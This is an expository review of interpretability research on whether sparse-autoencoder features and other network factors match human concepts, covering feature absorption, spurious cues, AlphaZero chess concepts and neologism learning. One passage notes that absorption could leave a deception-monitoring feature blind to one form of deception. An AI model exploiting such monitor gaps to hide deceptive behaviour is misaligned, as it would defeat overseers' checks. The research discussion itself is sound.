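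Whether a factor counts as a blend also depends on the user's vocabulary. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, suggest that one of its layers may represent bishops and knights together instead of bishops alone. A beginner would see a mixture of two pieces, but experienced players call both "minor pieces".

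### Feature absorption

One sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that is active on most words beginning with S. A user would reasonably label it "starts with S", but the feature is inactive on the word "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this problem feature absorption and trace it to the pressure towards sparsity, which also favoured the category "dog except golden retriever".

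Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). Since "short" starts with S, its activation is (1, 1), while other S words give (1, 0). A dictionary with one direction per concept uses two active features for "short", with a total strength of 2. Another dictionary, with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, uses only its second feature for "short", with a strength of 1.41. The encoder must keep the first feature inactive on "short", and it can do this with the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second is sparser.

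Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. One feature was present in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. The team then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one. The autoencoder's feature for the common one was now inactive whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the examples that contained the common feature.

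Researchers tested Gemma with prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter. No autoencoder had letter features that matched the probes. The "starts with S" feature reached an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" a feature for that word was active instead. The word feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. However, its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction as the main feature usually does.

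Setting the feature for "short" to zero damaged Gemma's spelling of the word far more than removing any other feature did. Once the part of the feature that pointed along the probe was removed, setting the rest to zero had no significant effect. The feature had evidently absorbed the information about the letter.

Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the letter feature is merely weak or several other features share its role. The test also cannot be used in the later layers of Gemma, where the information about the letter has already moved to another position in the text. Karvonen and colleagues later removed the step that alters the network, so that the test would work in every layer.

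Ordinary feature splitting divides a concept into recognisable categories. In one dictionary, the letter L had separate features for upper and lower case. Absorption can instead leave a feature whose accurate label is "starts with S, except for 'short'", a category that nobody uses. The exceptions are also hard to find, since a user could check twenty S words without encountering one. Chanin and colleagues warn that this matters most for monitoring. A feature for deceptive behaviour could be inactive on one common form of deception because that form has its own feature.

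### Cues that stand in for a category

Some photographs of skin lesions include coloured calibration patches, and in one large collection these patches appear with benign lesions. Users could easily label a factor that responds to the patches "benign lesion".

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) measured how far such a cue can mislead a classifier by inserting a patch into each image of a malignant lesion that the classifier had recognised correctly. The classifier then got 74.9% of these images wrong.

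A factor that tracks coloured patches matches a human category, though not the medical one a doctor wants. As long as patches and benign lesions occur together, comparing the factor with the diagnosis will not show which of the two it tracks. To find out, the experimenter has to break the association, as Xiang and colleagues did by adding patches to malignant lesions.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

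A factor can also be coherent and useful but new to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such factors in AlphaZero, which plays better than any human and never trained on human games.

AlphaZero examines many possible continuations of a position before it selects a move. The team compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it rated highest with the activations z⁻ along an inferior one. They then looked for a direction v such that

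v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

so that whatever v measures is at least as strong throughout the better line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that qualified, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which leaves out irrelevant neurons. (A direction made up of zeros also satisfies this formula, so the actual calculation presumably requires a positive margin.)

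Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first kept only concepts that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. Training on positions that illustrated the concept had to help more than training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested for novelty by reconstructing each direction from activations on AlphaZero's games and from activations on human games. It kept the directions that were reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder and left under 2% of the original candidates.

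Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
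| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the mix of rises and falls implies at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. The gain would still be more than twice the error.

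It is less certain that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that studying AlphaZero's play may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but only the experiment with the weaker version of AlphaZero included such a comparison.

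One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combines immediate threats with long-term plans. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's solution first attacks with the bishop, which provokes a pawn move, and then retreats to the same square. The pawn move exposes the black king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Players are familiar with provoking a weakness, but this use of it surprised the grandmaster.

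An earlier version of the study also describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space while behind in material, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that human players give more weight to rules of thumb about material and king safety.

The grandmasters saw no labels for the concepts. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and described one roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They also concede that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can learn from the selected positions than that each direction represents a single idea.

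### Why factors might match human categories

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's activations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero developed these concepts without seeing any human games, so chess itself may favour them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, extends this idea to the world in general. It holds that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that very different minds will converge on them. Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise with the idea of a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the data. A quantity Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

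- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- Either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

For example, suppose two people each toss the same biased coin 10,000 times. Once we know the bias, seeing one person's tosses doesn't help us predict the other's. We can also estimate the bias closely from either person's tosses alone, so the bias approximately meets both conditions.

Any other quantity Λ′ that, when fixed, makes the two sets of tosses X₁ and X₂ independent must also determine the bias. We can still calculate the bias from either set, so the two results are independent but always agree. Independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so the bias is fixed once Λ′ is. Any model that fully explains the connection between the two sets therefore contains the bias in some form.

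Natural latents give a reason to expect that a network represents certain information in some form, but much less reason to expect one factor for each human concept. For example, the rotated factors w₁ and w₂ contain both the size and the brightness of the square, but neither property has a factor of its own.

The same limit applies to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. They argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared model of reality. As evidence, they tested whether pictures that a vision network represents similarly have captions that a language model represents similarly. The match was closer for better language models, though the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activations does not change which inputs are close together, so even a perfect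 score would not show that the networks share the same individual factors. People might also judge similarity differently from the networks.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out that essentially all human languages have words for certain concepts, including "river", "red" and "round". They suggest that any efficient vocabulary tends towards such concepts.

### Why they might not

Many categories depend on what people want. Whether a plant is a weed depends on whether a gardener wants it there, not only on the plant itself. Other categories depend on culture. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the examples of Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, and Korean "jeong", an affection that develops only over time. A network trained on enough text may learn these words, but one trained on photographs is unlikely to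 develop the same categories.

Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can change a classifier's answer, so the classifier must be using distinctions that people do not see. Training also optimizes a network to predict its data, whether or not its factors make sense to people. For example, a factor for words ending in "-el" can help a language model predict the next letters, even though hardly anyone needs that category.

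Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass human abilities, although they accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up. Others might argue that larger models will eventually converge on human concepts. The chess study supports Hewitt and colleagues for a narrow set of difficult positions. Better models could still keep ordinary concepts such as "river", so both sides could be right about different concepts.

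The published examples do not show how common each kind is. As Barez and colleagues note, most interpretability research focuses on concepts that people easily understand, so unfamiliar factors have received less attention.

### Recent tests

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested whether networks have a definite set of basic features. Their theory assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly needs at least 2K features for some of them. They also prove that, under further conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common.

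One study trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For PCA, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

These results are more encouraging than the earlier findings about changing dictionary size. They indirectly support the expectation that features will match human concepts, since a network without stable features could hardly match stable concepts. But a feature can recur in every dictionary and still mean nothing to people, and each comparison only used dictionaries of a single network.

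Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested more directly how well discovered concepts cover those that people have marked. They took 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 Wikipedia passages, each with a short list of concepts written by people. For each passage, they averaged Gemma-2-9B's activations over all the words and asked three methods to name five concepts from the average alone:

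- a sparse autoencoder, whose active features a language model turned into a list
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- HARP, a language-model agent that searches a database of 26 million activations stored with the text around them

HARP retrieves the stored activations closest to the target, proposes what their texts have in common, and averages some of those activations to form a direction. It then subtracts that direction from the target and repeats the search with the remainder. A language-model judge compared the five concepts with the human list. HARP covered the most human concepts on both sets of passages. Overall, its coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the other two methods.

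The gap means that failures to recover a human concept often occur because of the method, since the network must have represented the concept if HARP can find it from the same activation. But the comparison somewhat favours HARP. Its database at first contained few legal documents, and the researchers added some after seeing poor results on the bills. Adding documents for the other methods would have required retraining them. The test also does not show how many of the autoencoder's features have no human counterpart, because it looks only for concepts that people had listed.

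### Merging, splitting and correcting factors

Someone who finds an absorbed concept can merge the features that carry it. For example, a detector for "starts with S" could combine the letter feature with the feature for "short". Finding all the features to merge is difficult, because the usual search adds a feature to the group only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and a feature for one word out of thousands will rarely do that. Splitting a feature that blends concepts is difficult because there may be several reasonable ways to divide it.

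A larger dictionary might avoid some of this work. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory predicts that general features lost as a dictionary grows will return when it grows further, provided the number of active features is suitable. They found examples in tests on prefixes, places and species, and recovery at every level was best in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 features. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, but they stopped at about 65,000 features and studied single words instead of whole texts. A feature that returns may still have gaps. Other researchers are redesigning the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds in hierarchies of features, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test for absorption from first letters to families of concepts.

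Annotating a few examples is often the way to align factors with known concepts that takes the least effort, as with Locatello's image models. But the factors will still include a spurious cue if it appears with the concept in every annotated example.

With annotations for many concepts, one can correct the directions themselves, as Erogullari and colleagues did for celebrity portraits. They minimise

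L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV measures how poorly the directions fit the annotations, and each row of C is one direction with length 1. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between directions, and subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's cosine with itself. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 therefore add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty, and perpendicular ones add nothing.

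The weight α sets the trade-off. If it is too large, training will probably return random perpendicular directions that no longer identify their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues therefore monitor how well each direction separates the annotated examples, and suggest stopping when this gets much worse. They can also penalise chosen pairs more strongly and leave the rest mostly alone. In either case the user has imposed the separation, so the corrected directions are weaker evidence of how the network itself divides faces.

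### New words for machine concepts

Forcing a useful but unfamiliar factor into an existing category discards what is new about it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words instead. They would call a network's version of sentiment "sentiment_M", to remind people that it may differ from the human concept. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, as "doomscrolling" is.

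In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word, using 2,100 examples of answers with a certain property. A user could then ask for that kind of answer by using the new word.

They also asked Gemma to describe each new word or give synonyms for it, and tested these by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each one produced. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

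| Property | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked, but even one that works on a model can mislead a person. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models responded as if "lack" meant "brief", which few people would do, although the models may have learned this from similar data.

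These experiments taught a model concepts that people had chosen. Teaching people a machine's concept takes more work, because they have to learn from examples when to use the new word. The chess study needed four of the world's best players and many hours of their time. An ordinary description takes less work where one exists. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people named a model's concepts after seeing only their most characteristic words, and the names averaged 4.1 words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description may exist for any concept, but argue that people cannot easily reason with a concept if they have to repeat a paragraph each time they refer to it.

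### Probes for known concepts, dictionaries for unknown ones

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to search for concepts that nobody has specified, and other methods to detect or change concepts that are already specified.

Two large studies compared sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or the annotations contained added errors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder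 did. Prompting and further training also worked better than strengthening a feature for making the model write about a concept.

This is unsurprising for detection, because an autoencoder's features come from the activation. They cannot contain more information about the text than the activation does, and they usually contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. Absorption adds gaps that a probe trained on annotated examples does not have.

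A probe can only look for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. An autoencoder can instead list thousands of candidates. For example, a researcher who wants to know which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it can check which candidates predict clicks. The answer might be "surprise", which everyone understands but nobody had thought to test. Peng, Movva and colleagues, who give this example, call a concept "unknown" if the user could not have specified it in advance. Finding concepts that people do not have at all is a more ambitious aim, and their examples do not show that autoencoders can do it.

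Balasubramanian and Feizi's results also cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders are the best tool for discovery, because HARP found more of the main concepts without training a dictionary. But HARP starts from one activation at a time, so someone searching a whole collection for an unexpected pattern still benefits from a fixed list of features to count across every text.

The division of labour also makes annotation necessary again, because training a probe for each discovery requires annotated examples. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the same trade-off for models that use concepts to make predictions, and add that people trust annotated concepts more.

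### Starting with words

Another option is to produce concepts as words from the start, so that nobody has to name them afterwards. Xiang and colleagues' S²COPE does this for images. A language model that can read images writes several descriptions of each picture. CLIP, a network that measures how well texts and images match, then scores each description by

R = log(match with its own image / total match with all images in the batch)

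where the match is an exponential function of CLIP's similarity. A description that fits only its own image scores close to 0. One that fits 100 images equally well, such as "a photograph of a bird", scores log(1/100), or about −4.6. Training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times. It uses no annotations of the training images.

To test the concepts, the team scored each image by its similarity to each concept in a fixed list and trained a simple classifier on these scores. Across eight data sets, the classifier was on average 7.37 percentage points more accurate than whichever of four earlier concept-based methods did best on each set. Training on descriptions raised accuracy from 71.15% to 85.00% on photographs of plants and animals, and from 60.83% to 83.55% on images of gravitational-wave data. Ten volunteers compared the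 descriptions for 39 images with those from the untrained version, and about 96% of the time they found the new ones more informative.

S²COPE also produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" for the skin photographs, although it had been given no information about the calibration patches. Removing the training images that matched such concepts and retraining the classifier cut the errors caused by inserted patches from 74.9% to 59.9%, so the classifier still failed on most of the altered images. The researchers did use annotations of the patches to decide which groups of concepts to filter on.

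This approach gives up the original goal of explaining a particular network. S²COPE describes images, so it could label a photograph as dark without showing whether the ResNet50 used the darkness to classify a traffic light as a jack-o'-lantern. Its concepts also still need testing, because the score for "orange circular marker" is CLIP's similarity score, which might also respond to orange skin. S²COPE is unlikely to find anything like the unnamed chess concepts found in AlphaZero, because every concept starts as a phrase that the language model can write and CLIP can match.
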